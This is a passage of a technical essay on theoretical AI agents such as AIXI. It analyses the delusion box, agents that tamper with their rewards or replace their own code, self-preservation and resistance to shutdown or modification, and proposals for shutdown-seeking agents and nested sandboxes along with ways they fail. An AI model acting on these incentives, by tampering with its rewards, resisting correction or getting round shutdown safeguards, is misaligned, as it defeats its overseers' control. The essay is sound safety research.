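Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, as in equation 4. Their main result, Statement 6, concerns a special case in which the only two programs that can ever run are the original code $c_0$ and a simpleton that sets the box to output 0. The original code can also falsify its reward without losing any information about the world. Under these conditions, an optimal reward-seeking agent that knows its environment is equivalent to an optimal survival agent.

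Both agents weigh future steps the same way, so Ring and Orseau only need to show that the agents' scores match at each step. They argue that the reward is 1 if and only if the original code ran.

If the original code ran, the reward is 1. The agent gives up nothing by setting the box to output a reward of 1, because it can still use its action on the inner environment for other purposes. An agent that received less than 1 would not be maximising its reward, so it would not be optimal.

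Conversely, if the reward is 1, the original code ran, because the only alternative, the simpleton, always sets the reward to 0. The agent's total reward over its window is therefore the number of steps at which its original code runs, and it can increase this total only by surviving longer.

This effect appears in the earlier example, where a safe action gives a reward of 0.8 and a risky action gives 1 but carries a 10% chance of replacement by a simpleton. With a delusion box, both actions give 1, so over ten steps, always playing safe is worth 10 and always taking the risk is worth 6.51. Without the box, the agent took the risk if its window covered three steps or fewer, but with the box it avoids the risk whenever its window covers at least two steps, because the risky action no longer gives a higher reward.

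Always taking the risk was worth 5.86 to the survival agent, rather than 6.51. Its score at each step depends on the code the environment returns at the end of the step, while the reward depends on the code that ran during the step. Ring and Orseau do not discuss this difference. It makes the reward-seeking agent slightly more short-sighted than a survival agent with the same window, but does not affect the substance of the argument. The two agents also set the box differently. A survival agent generally has no use for it, but would use it in a world that rewrote the code of any agent that did not.

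A reward-seeking agent with a working box no longer responds to the rewards its designers offer. Actions that used to bring rewards of 0.8 and 0 are now worth the same to it, unless they affect the agent's code differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related argument about AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. If an agent expects to be able to tamper with its rewards, its best policy includes preventing anyone from turning off its computer or ending the tampering. The mere possibility of future tampering would therefore give the agent a strong goal of self-preservation and incentives to deceive. But this applies only to an agent that understands how its reward reaches it. A simpler agent may merely have learned to associate high reward with actions that satisfy people.

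Ring and Orseau also expect a learning agent to behave like the optimal one and to become identical to it in the limit. They do not prove this, and AIXI's tendency to explore too little is a reason to doubt that it holds in general. A learning agent might never discover the box or what threatens its code.

### When the replacement also keeps the box running

The second half of the proof depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If the simpleton replaces the agent's program and keeps the box's reward at 1, the reward is the same at every step whichever program runs. The agent is therefore indifferent to replacement and would give up no reward to prevent it, because it protects its code only to keep the reward coming.

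Many replacements would fall somewhere in between. If the replacement earns a constant reward $s$ per step, the reward at each step is

$$s + (1-s)\cdot[\text{the original code ran}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For any $s$ below 1, this ranks plans exactly as the bracket alone does. The agent therefore makes the same choices whether the replacement earns 0 or 0.99. The box already supplies all the reward the agent can get, so even a small loss from replacement is enough to decide its behaviour.

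The size of the loss would matter if the agent had to give up reward to protect itself. With 100 steps left, a permanent replacement reduces its reward by 100 if $s = 0$ but by only 1 if $s = 0.99$, and the agent would never give up more than that to prevent the change.

Statement 6 is more sensitive to the assumption that only two programs can run. Suppose there is a third, a tiny "box-keeper" that only sets the reward to 1 and names itself as its successor. At each step, the environment has a 10% chance of turning the original code into a simpleton, but only a 1% chance of doing so to the box-keeper, which is easier to hide. Over ten steps, keeping the original code is worth 6.51, while naming the box-keeper as successor immediately is worth 9.56. The reward-seeking agent therefore replaces its own code. A survival agent would not, because it would score 0 at every step after the change.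 The two agents behave alike only while no other program would secure the reward better than the original code.

Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent that rewrites its own utility function so that every possible history scores 1. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards. In a milder case, it does not care whether anyone shuts it down. They do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome, but the outcome should depend on whether a shutdown lowers the agent's total score. The agent has a reason to resist if the steps after a shutdown add nothing to that total, but not if each still counts as 1.

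### Agents that blind themselves

The goal-seeking agent has to overwrite its observations to fake success, but it may need true observations to notice threats to its code. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes. The agent may first find a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue its goal in the inner environment without faking success, and use the box only if that is too dangerous. The outcome depends heavily on the goal.

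Because each step of delay halves the value of success, the agent also takes more risks with its code. Spending $k$ steps on safety is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than $2^k$. Suppose faking the goal takes three steps and the agent has a 50% chance of keeping its code for that long. Spending three steps to reach a perfectly safe hiding place first would double its chance of success but divide the value of success by eight, so the agent starts faking at once.

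Once the goal-seeking agent has reached its goal, honestly or otherwise, it has no reason to protect its code. By definition it can reach the goal only once, so every later step has a utility of 0 whatever program is running.

Ring and Orseau again allow only one replacement for the prediction-seeking agent, but this simpleton leaves the box open, letting true observations through. While the original code runs, the agent can feed itself observations that it always predicts correctly. If the simpleton takes over, the observations come from a complex world, and the agent's utility function registers many errors for a long time. The optimal prediction-seeking agent therefore avoids replacement, much as a survival agent does.

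But while the predictor uses the delusion box, it can't see threats to its code. To see them, it must let true observations through, which brings the prediction errors it wants to avoid. Ring and Orseau call this the agent's "cruel dilemma". The agent loses at most one correct prediction by looking at the world once, but it could lose nearly all the correct predictions left in the window if it is replaced. With 100 steps left, a look can therefore be worthwhile if it lowers the chance of replacement by a little over one percentage point. A far-sighted predictor should let true observations through from time to time, although gathering information may itself be dangerous. Ring and Orseau still expect the agent to find the box quite appealing.

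The conclusion about the prediction-seeking agent is also less robust, because it depends on which simpleton replaces the agent. The simpleton in the reward-seeking case sets every observation to 0, which is very easy to predict. A prediction-seeking agent would lose almost nothing if that program replaced it, so it would have little reason to protect its code. If the simpletons were swapped, the reward-seeking agent would still resist replacement, unless a simpleton that left the box open would always receive a reward of 1 for its fixed action.

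### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is different

The knowledge-seeking agent also has reason to protect its code, because it would stop choosing informative actions if it became a simpleton. But Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent.

The argument is clearer for a closely related agent that seeks surprise. Its utility is 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction and 0 otherwise. If we assume that after a replacement the agent receives only a predictable 0, any surprise implies that the original code is still running. Survival is therefore necessary for utility but not sufficient, because an intact agent can still predict its next observation correctly and score 0. The box doesn't help, because the agent can predict what it has set the box to output, so it must keep looking for something new in the world.

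A knowledge-seeking agent will therefore risk its code when it expects to learn enough. Suppose the environments it has not ruled out have a total weight of 0.2, and a safe plan would reduce this to 0.1 by the end of its horizon. A dangerous experiment has a 90% chance of reducing the weight to 0.02 and a 10% chance of replacing the agent's code with a simpleton's, after which the weight stays at 0.2. The expected weight after the experiment is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038, which is below the safe plan's 0.1, so the agent runs the experiment. If success would only reduce the weight to 0.09, the expected weight would be 0.101, and the agent would choose the safe plan. A survival agent would choose the safe plan in both cases. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as "somewhat more timorous" once the environment can alter its code.

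This agent too protects its code only as a means of gaining information. If the environment supplied plenty of information to whatever program was running, the agent would lose little if its code were replaced. Its acceptance of the Simpleton Gambit depends on such an environment.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it remains interested in every part of its environment, whereas the other three agents become absorbed in some inner value and lose interest in the world. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) added that the agent is fully autonomous, because it needs no teacher to define rewards. He also proved that, for a class of horizon functions, the agent's behaviour converges to the best possible for its objective, which is not true of AIXI.

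A knowledge-seeking agent also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting, because exploring is its goal. A reward-seeking agent must give up some reward to look for better sources of it.

### Addiction to noise

In 2013, Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent, which could not fool itself with a delusion box, worked only in deterministic environments. Given a source of random signals, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He conceded that one could well call this a form of self-delusion.

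Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain the fault by writing out the probability that the agent assigns to an observation $e$:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the agent's confidence in environment $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability of $e$ in that environment. If every environment is deterministic, $\nu(e)$ is always 0 or 1. An observation can then be improbable only because the agent is unsure which environment it is in, so seeing it always rules out at least one environment. In a random environment, an observation can also be improbable because $\nu(e)$ is small, and seeing it may teach the agent nothing. The utility function $-\rho(h)$ rewards improbable observations in both cases.

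Suppose an agent can open a door that shows which of two equally likely worlds it is in, or watch a screen that displays one of 1,000 pictures at random. Opening the door halves the probability of the agent's history, while watching the screen divides it by 1,000. If the agent only watches the screen for ten steps, its history has a probability of $1000^{-10}$. Spending one of those steps on the door would make the probability 500 times as high. The agent's utility function assigns lower utility to more probable histories, so the agent never opens the door.

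Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the fault by changing what counts as knowledge. Their agent, KL-KSA, values the reduction in its own uncertainty:

$$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}}), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$$

The entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is 0 when the agent is certain which environment it is in, and it grows as the agent's confidence spreads over more environments. In the example, opening the door reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0 and watching the screen leaves it unchanged, so the agent opens the door. Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA does not count noise as information and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take.

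*AIXIjs* tested the difference on a 10 × 10 grid where a tile next to the starting point emitted random observations. An agent with the old utility function stopped exploring and watched the noise, as did a variant that uses the logarithm of the probability, but KL-KSA ignored the tile.

In a second test, the only source of randomness was a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. When the agents started out unsure about every tile, KL-KSA had explored 98.8% of the grid on average after 200 steps, compared with 86.9% for the old utility function and 72.7% for the logarithmic one. When they knew the whole layout except for the dispenser's position, the averages were 77.2%, 66.2% and 65.9%, with large differences between runs. The advantage was smaller because KL-KSA had nothing more to learn once it found the dispenser, so it then wandered at random.

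*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) confirms that both kinds of agent converge to optimal behaviour if the world is deterministic and computable, so the repair matters only for worlds with real randomness. Practical systems that learn through curiosity have the same difficulty, called the noisy-TV problem, because they are often rewarded for observations they failed to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding a system for improvements in its predictions instead. Unpredictable noise produces no improvement, and the paper proves that in theory this reward rises and falls with information gain, the quantity that KL-KSA maximises.

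### Behaving as designed

Ring and Orseau recommend the knowledge-seeking agent because it behaves in accordance with its design, but it could still harm people. Neither version of its utility function gives any weight to people, so the agent would carry out a destructive experiment if it expected to learn more from it than from a harmless one. It also has a reason to stop others, including its designers, from changing its code when the change would leave it knowing less.

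Thorough exploration can also destroy the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied reward-seeking agents that explore enough to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, including random ones. They assumed that the true environment offers no way to receive almost maximal reward forever. They proved that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes so restricted that it no longer can. Cohen and colleagues count such a restriction as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world.

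The theorem holds because such an agent can never be sure that an option that was bad before is still bad, so it has to keep retrying everything. The survival agent in Ring and Orseau's Statement 5 has the opposite fault. It stops trying an action, so it never learns that the danger has passed.

A delusion box that gave a reward of 1 forever would violate the theorem's assumption about reward. But Cohen and colleagues say that their results apply to all existing agents of this type even without that assumption. Two of these agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by temporarily acting like a knowledge-seeking agent.

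KL-KSA seeks no reward, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Orseau and colleagues proved that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn. It therefore has a reason to avoid traps it can predict, but it cannot avoid a danger it has no evidence of. A proof that an agent is eventually optimal would not show that it avoids traps. An agent in an inescapable trap passes the usual test of optimality, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it defers to the mentor less and less often.

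### The condition for keeping one's code

Everitt and colleagues also proved that an agent judging each future step by the utility function it will have then does best to adopt one that scores everything as 1. They showed that an agent that uses its present utility function but does not foresee how a modification will change its behaviour is indifferent to modification, and may damage itself by accident. Only an agent that has this foresight and judges by its present utility function is sure to avoid harmful changes to itself.

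Equation 4 meets both requirements, so the agent judges imposed changes to its code the same way it judges changes it chooses. It opposes a change that it expects to lower its utility by its present standard, and welcomes one that it expects to raise it. The guarantee does not hold for imposed changes, because an environment that writes the code can override the agent's choice and install a program that performs arbitrarily badly.

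Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's observations do not depend on which modifications it has made. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption, which is why a reward-seeking agent can meet both requirements and still accept it. The condition does not stop an agent from using the delusion box, because the box changes the agent's observations but not its utility function. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent that meets the condition will not rewrite its utility function to count every game as a win, but it may tamper with the chess program that reports its results.

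The table below gives the behaviour of each agent when a delusion box is available and the environment can rewrite its code.

| Objective | Use of the box | Protection of the code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sets every reward to 1 | Strong, unless a replacement would secure the reward equally well | The original code keeps the box paying |
| Reaching a goal | Fakes success if this is quicker or safer than the honest route | Limited before success, none afterwards | Delay is costly, and the agent can succeed only once |
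| Correct prediction | Feeds itself predictable observations | Strong if a replacement would let in a complex world, weak if it would not | Unpredictable observations cause errors |
| Knowledge | Does not use it consistently | Moderate, as the agent takes risks that teach it enough | It needs its code to choose informative actions, but survival alone teaches it nothing |
| Survival | Uses it only where this helps to preserve the code | Takes priority over everything else | The utility function refers to the code itself |

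## When does an agent avoid its own end, ignore it or seek it?

A simpleton that replaces an agent's code still acts and receives observations, so equation 4 can score what follows. If the environment destroys the code without replacing it, there is nothing left to score, and the agent has to compare having a future with having none. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AIXI's mathematics already contains such a comparison, although nobody designed it to. The outcome depends on whether rewards are positive or negative.

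### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print observations, and a program can stop printing. It may halt, or it may go on computing forever without producing anything more. Suppose that after the agent's next action, programs with 60% of the remaining weight print observation A, programs with 30% print B, and programs with 10% print nothing. The probabilities of A and B then add up to only 0.9. A model whose probabilities can fall short of 1 in this way is a semimeasure, while a model whose probabilities always add up to 1 is a measure. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

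$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)$$

AIXI cannot simply leave out the silent programs. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually print its next observation.

Another remedy is to divide each probability by their sum, which turns 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.67 and 0.33. This is called Solomonoff normalisation, after Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on. But normalisation makes the prior harder to compute. A computer can approach $\rho(h)$ from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints $h$, so the estimate never falls. A normalised estimate can rise or fall, because the sum it is divided by also grows. Martin and colleagues point out that no universal prior can both be a measure and allow this approximation from below, so AIXI uses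 a semimeasure.

### Two definitions of death

Martin and colleagues propose interpreting the semimeasure loss as the probability that the agent dies. Under this definition, called semimeasure-death, an agent dies when the environment returns no observation after its action. A policy gives an action only for a history that ends in an observation, so without one the agent cannot act again. The definition can represent any pattern of risk, because for every sequence of death probabilities, some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

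Their other definition uses a death-state, in which the agent receives the same observation and the same reward $r^d$ forever, whatever it does. The reward determines how good or bad death is. The content of the observation doesn't matter, because the agent can do nothing about it.

To connect the definitions, Martin and colleagues build a second environment $\mu'$ from an environment $\mu$ with some semimeasure loss. They add a death observation that never occurs in $\mu$ and carries a reward of 0. Ordinary observations keep their probabilities, and the death observation gets whatever probability is missing, so the probabilities in $\mu'$ always add up to 1. Once the death observation has appeared, it repeats forever.

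Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$. A policy's value is a sum over all future steps and all histories that might lead to them, with each reward multiplied by its probability and its horizon weight. A history that ends in an ordinary observation has the same probability and reward in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$. A history that ends in the death observation has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the sum for $\mu'$, and the two sums are equal.

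For instance, suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.3 at each step it survives and has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Over two steps, its value in $\mu$ is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.513. In $\mu'$ there are two extra terms, 0.1 × 0 and 0.19 × 0, which leave the total unchanged.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without any explicit representation of it. They also think the agreement between two such different definitions suggests that both capture something general about death. This seems too generous, since they set the death-state's reward to 0 themselves, and no other reward would have made the values agree. Theorem 5 shows that an agent with this kind of model behaves as if death had a reward of 0, but it doesn't address whether death ought to count as 0.

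### Avoiding death and seeking it

Theorems 7 and 8 concern a universal agent that knows the true environment $\mu$. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some action $a'$ leads to certain and immediate death, and that at least one action has a value other than 0. After $a'$, every observation has probability 0, so the value of $a'$ is 0 (Lemma 6).

By Theorem 7, the agent will not take $a'$ if no reward is negative. Some other action has a nonzero value, which must then be positive, so that action is better than $a'$.

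By Theorem 8, if every reward is negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. Any other action brings a negative reward with some probability, and no later reward can make up for it, so its value is below 0, the value of death. The rewards must be strictly negative, because if they ranged from −1 to 0, an agent that could get 0 at every remaining step would be indifferent between living and dying.

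The theorems do not cover agents with both positive and negative rewards, but the same comparison with 0 applies. Suppose an agent faces three steps with a reward of −0.5 each, then seven with a reward of 0.4 each. The total is 1.3, so it prefers to live. If its horizon covers only the next four steps, the total is −1.1 and it prefers to die, because it counts only one of the seven good steps.

Theorem 8 also requires that the means of death be available immediately. An agent without such means may work towards them. If it expects a reward of −0.7 at each of ten steps, it would accept three steps at −1 to be able to die after them, since a total of −3 is better than −7.

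### Subtracting 1 from every reward

An agent has ten steps left and expects a reward of 0.3 at each. It can carry on or take an action that ends its existence at once. Carrying on is worth 3 and death is worth 0, so it chooses to carry on.

Now its designers subtract 1 from every reward. Each step now gives a reward of −0.7, continuing has a value of −7, and death still has a value of 0. The agent therefore ends its existence, although only the rewards have changed.

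The designers could instead represent death as a death-state and subtract 1 from its reward too. The reward for death is then −1 at each of the ten steps, for a total of −10. Living totals −7, so the agent lives, and the margin is 3, as it was at the start.

| Added to every reward | Value of living | Value of death at a fixed 0 | Choice | Value of death if its reward shifts too | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
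| 0 | 3 | 0 | Live | 0 | Live |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0 | Live | −2 | Live |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | −3 | Live |
| −0.4 | −1 | 0 | Die | −4 | Live |
| −1 | −7 | 0 | Die | −10 | Live |

Normally this kind of rescaling makes no difference. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that designers can replace every reward $r$ by $cr + d$, with $c$ positive, without changing the optimal policies, provided the environment is a measure. In that case the agent receives a reward at each of $n$ steps whatever it does, so a plan with value $V$ has the new value

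$$V' = cV + dn$$

Every plan gains or loses the same amount $dn$, and their order stays the same. In a semimeasure, the agent receives rewards only while it is alive. If $T$ is the number of steps at which it receives one, the new value is

$$V' = cV + d\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

The agent's expected lifetime $\mathbb{E}[T]$ differs from plan to plan, so adding a negative $d$ to each reward penalises plans in proportion to that lifetime, while a positive $d$ favours plans under which the agent lives longer. Multiplying rewards by a positive number, without adding anything, does not change which plans the agent prefers.

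The agent is indifferent to death only when the total reward it expects from living is exactly 0. In the example, this happens at a shift of −0.3, and a shift of −0.29 or −0.31 gives the agent a preference again. Designers who want an agent to be indifferent to being stopped can hardly rely on hitting this point, because the rewards an agent expects change with its circumstances.

A shift too small to make an agent suicidal can still change how it treats risk. Suppose that in the earlier choice between a safe reward of 0.8 and a risky reward of 1, the risk is a 10% chance of death instead of the simpleton. Over ten steps, the safe plan is still worth 8 and the risky plan 6.51. If the designers subtract 0.5 from the rewards, the safe plan is worth 3 and the risky plan 3.26. The agent now prefers the risky plan, even though both plans are still better than immediate death.

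### Where the zero comes from

Martin and colleagues say that the choice of reward range in a sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself. One may object that the whole effect is an artefact of how the sum of rewards is written. Death has the same value as a reward of 0 only because missing terms add nothing to the sum, and writing the sum another way can give death a different value.

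Leike and Hutter analyse one such alternative, the iterative value function, which Hutter had used in earlier work. Like the one-line formula for AIXI, it multiplies the total reward of a complete history by the probability of that history. A history that breaks off before the last step adds nothing, so even the rewards the agent received before it died don't count. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Another gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative value function assigns the first action a value of 0, so an agent using it prefers the second, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The recursion that Martin and colleagues use counts every reward the agent receives, so an agent using it prefers the first. The two methods agree whenever the probabilities add up to 1.

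Normalisation makes an agent ignore death. If an action has a 10% chance of killing the agent, the normalised model divides the probabilities of the outcomes it survives by 0.9, which makes survival certain in the model. The agent therefore takes the risky action in the example, as it would with the traditional recursion. When death is certain, normalisation is undefined because it would require dividing by 0.

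Leike and Hutter chose the recursion because it is easier to approximate, and they declined to debate whether environments can really end. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the value of 0 is not explicit in the agent's model. They suggest that designers who want a different value add a death-state and set its reward. The designers would then have to decide what death is worth to the agent.

### Self-destruction as a safety device

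Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using Theorem 8 as the basis for a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it shows signs of dangerous ability. Designers normally have to specify those signs in advance, and a sufficiently intelligent system may find a way around them. They would not need to specify them for an agent with negative rewards, because once it became competent enough, it would have a reason to destroy itself instead of improving itself further. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

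Theorem 8 covers only the case where certain death is one action away. Before that, the agent has a reason to do whatever brings its end closer or makes it more certain. Suppose it expects −0.7 at each of 100 steps and has a single chance to end its existence. An immediate attempt has a 50% chance of success, so it is worth −35. If the agent first spends ten steps on preparations that raise the chance to 99%, the plan is worth −7 − 0.63 = −7.63. The agent therefore prepares, which might mean disabling the people who would otherwise save it.

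The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson are more optimistic. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), they propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and making shutdown hard for them to achieve. For example, people might keep the off button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and offer the system access to the button in return for useful work. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off. However, a system trained to press the button might adopt pressing it as its goal, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied might instil the goal of shutdown more deeply.

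A common objection is that a system with the goal of being shut down would manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system with slightly too little computing power to do anything further. Doing the work would then be the quicker way to its goal. They also argue that a system which has shut down cannot keep taking extreme measures to make sure it succeeded, as a system with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might. It would have to take any such measures before trying to shut down. They think that trying to overpower people first would usually be a poor plan, since people might block the attempt and could also simply let the system shut down.

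That reply is weaker for an agent that wants to make sure nobody ever restarts it. Goldstein and Robinson mention a system that considers itself identical with all its copies and tries to destroy the world so that every copy stays off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that a system might release other powerful AI systems before it shuts down, to ensure that its shutdown lasts. It might also delay shutdown while it rearranges the world to favour its plan. An agent with negative rewards loses reward at each step of delay, but the delay can still be worthwhile, as the calculation above shows.

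Conitzer proposes making a harmless exit easier than any harmful one. The system would sit inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to break out of it, and the off switch is just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. Conitzer concedes that designers may misjudge which abilities open the inner sandbox. They may also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system, which would defeat the safeguard's purpose.

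A system trained to seek shutdown might instead avoid it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses steps towards its goal with the goal itself. If such an agent earns some reward for each step towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The case for using Theorem 8 also depends on reading the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, as death. The main challenge to this reading comes from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), who say in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. Hutter also co-authored the proposal to read it this way.

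Semimeasure loss may not correspond to the agent's destruction. In Orseau's anvil example, a program can represent the robot's destruction by printing blank observations forever, which involves no semimeasure loss. Conversely, a program might print its next observation only after finding a number with some property. If no such number exists, the program prints nothing more, which produces semimeasure loss even though nothing has happened to the agent.

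Wyeth and Hutter therefore suggest treating the gap as ignorance about what comes next. The model then specifies a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. This set, called a credal set, contains every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations. In the example with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, if no other observation is possible, the probability of A could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, and B has the rest.

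An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning it into a single value. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which here equals the expected utility under the worst distribution in the set:

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \min_{p \,\in\, \mathrm{Core}(\nu)} \int u \, dp$$

Here $\nu$ is the semimeasure and $\mathrm{Core}(\nu)$ is its credal set. The agent chooses the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.

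Suppose A has probability 0.6 and reward 1, B has probability 0.3 and reward 0.2, and only the next step counts. If the missing 0.1 is the probability of death, with reward 0, the value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. If it represents ignorance, the worst case assigns all of it to B, and the value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Normalisation divides it between A and B in proportion to their probabilities, which gives a value of about 0.73.

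The death reading and the worst-case reading often lead to the same choices. Wyeth and Hutter prove in Theorem 11 that both readings assign every policy the same value if the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative values. The worst outcome after the predictions run out is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

The choices can differ when 0 is not the lowest reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If an end means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the safe policy is better. If an end means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. This minimum reward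 contributes 1 to the value of always choosing action 2, and the extra reward at the steps where 2 arrives contributes 1/3. The total is 4/3, so always choosing action 2 is better than the safe policy.

With negative rewards, the difference is reversed. In the example with ten steps at −0.7, suppose the possible rewards range from −1 to 0. An action after which the model predicts nothing is worth 0 on the death reading, so the agent takes it. On the worst-case reading it is worth −10, so the agent carries on. Adding a constant to every reward also shifts the worst case by the same amount, which restores the usual invariance under rescaling. An agent using the worst-case reading would never strictly prefer an action that leaves its model with no predictions, because no action can be worth less, so Martin and colleagues' tripwire would fail.

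Wyeth and Hutter give a mathematical argument for their reading. If the utility function is continuous and a computer can approximate it from below, then a computer can also approximate from below the worst-case value of a policy, provided the environment can be approximated in the same way. On the death reading with negative rewards, a computer generally cannot approximate the value from below. The practical benefit of their reading is modest, because computing near-optimal versions of AIXI requires only a weaker property. The death reading is also more flexible in one respect, because designers can assign any utility to a history that ends, and some of these assignments have no worst-case equivalent.

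In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation lacks sufficient justification and that any application to safety would come much later. The paper also acknowledges that treating the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent that assumed the best would expect the highest possible reward at every remaining step after an action with no predicted consequences, so it would choose that action over almost any other.

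## Can an agent learn that it can be destroyed?

An agent that already knows its environment knows which actions will kill it. AIXI has to estimate the danger from its history, which can never include its own death. Martin and colleagues worked out how this affects AIXI's beliefs, again treating semimeasure loss as the probability of death.

### What survival seems to prove

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, which sometimes kills the agent, and let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be its normalised copy, in which the agent cannot die. If $\mu$ assigns probability 0.54 to observation A, 0.36 to observation B and 0.1 to death, the copy assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The copy assigns each observation a higher probability than $\mu$ does, so whichever one the agent sees, Bayes's rule shifts its confidence towards the copy.

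Write $w_\mu(h)$ for the agent's confidence in $\mu$ after the history $h$, and $h' = hao$ for the history one step later. The ratio of the two confidences changes at each step by exactly the probability of surviving that step:

$$\frac{w_\mu(h')}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h')} = \big(1 - L(ha)\big)\,\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)}$$

The semimeasure loss $L$ is never negative, so the ratio never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk (Theorem 10). The only evidence that could favour $\mu$ is the agent's own death, which the agent cannot learn from.

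Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to a safe world and to one that has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After it has survived $n$ steps, it assigns the dangerous world a probability of $0.9^n/(1+0.9^n)$, even if that world is the true one.

| Steps survived | Probability of the dangerous world | Estimated risk at the next step | True risk in the dangerous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
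| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

The greater the danger, the faster a surviving agent stops believing in it. If the dangerous world gave the agent a 50% chance of dying at each step, an agent that survived ten steps would assign that world a probability of 0.1%.

The agent's reasoning is correct. If 1,000 such agents start in each world, then after ten steps all 1,000 in the safe world and about 349 in the dangerous one are still alive, so 26% of the survivors are in the dangerous world. But those survivors all underestimate the danger, and nothing they can observe will correct them.

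The error can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent must commit for ten steps to one of the earlier options, a safe reward of 0.8 or a reward of 1 that may carry a 10% risk of death. The safe option is worth 8. The risky option is worth 10 if the danger isn't real and 6.51 if it is, so the agent prefers the risky option when the probability it assigns to the danger is below about 57%. An agent that starts at 60% chooses the safe option. If its operators make it take the risk twice and it survives, its probability falls to 55%, and it then chooses the risky option without being made to.

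Theorem 11 shows that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. Theorem 9 gives the same limit for a safe environment, so in the long run the agent cannot use the estimate to tell whether its environment is safe. The proof shows that AIXI's predictions approach those of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. The expected sum of the squared differences between them over all time is at most $\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest description of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$.

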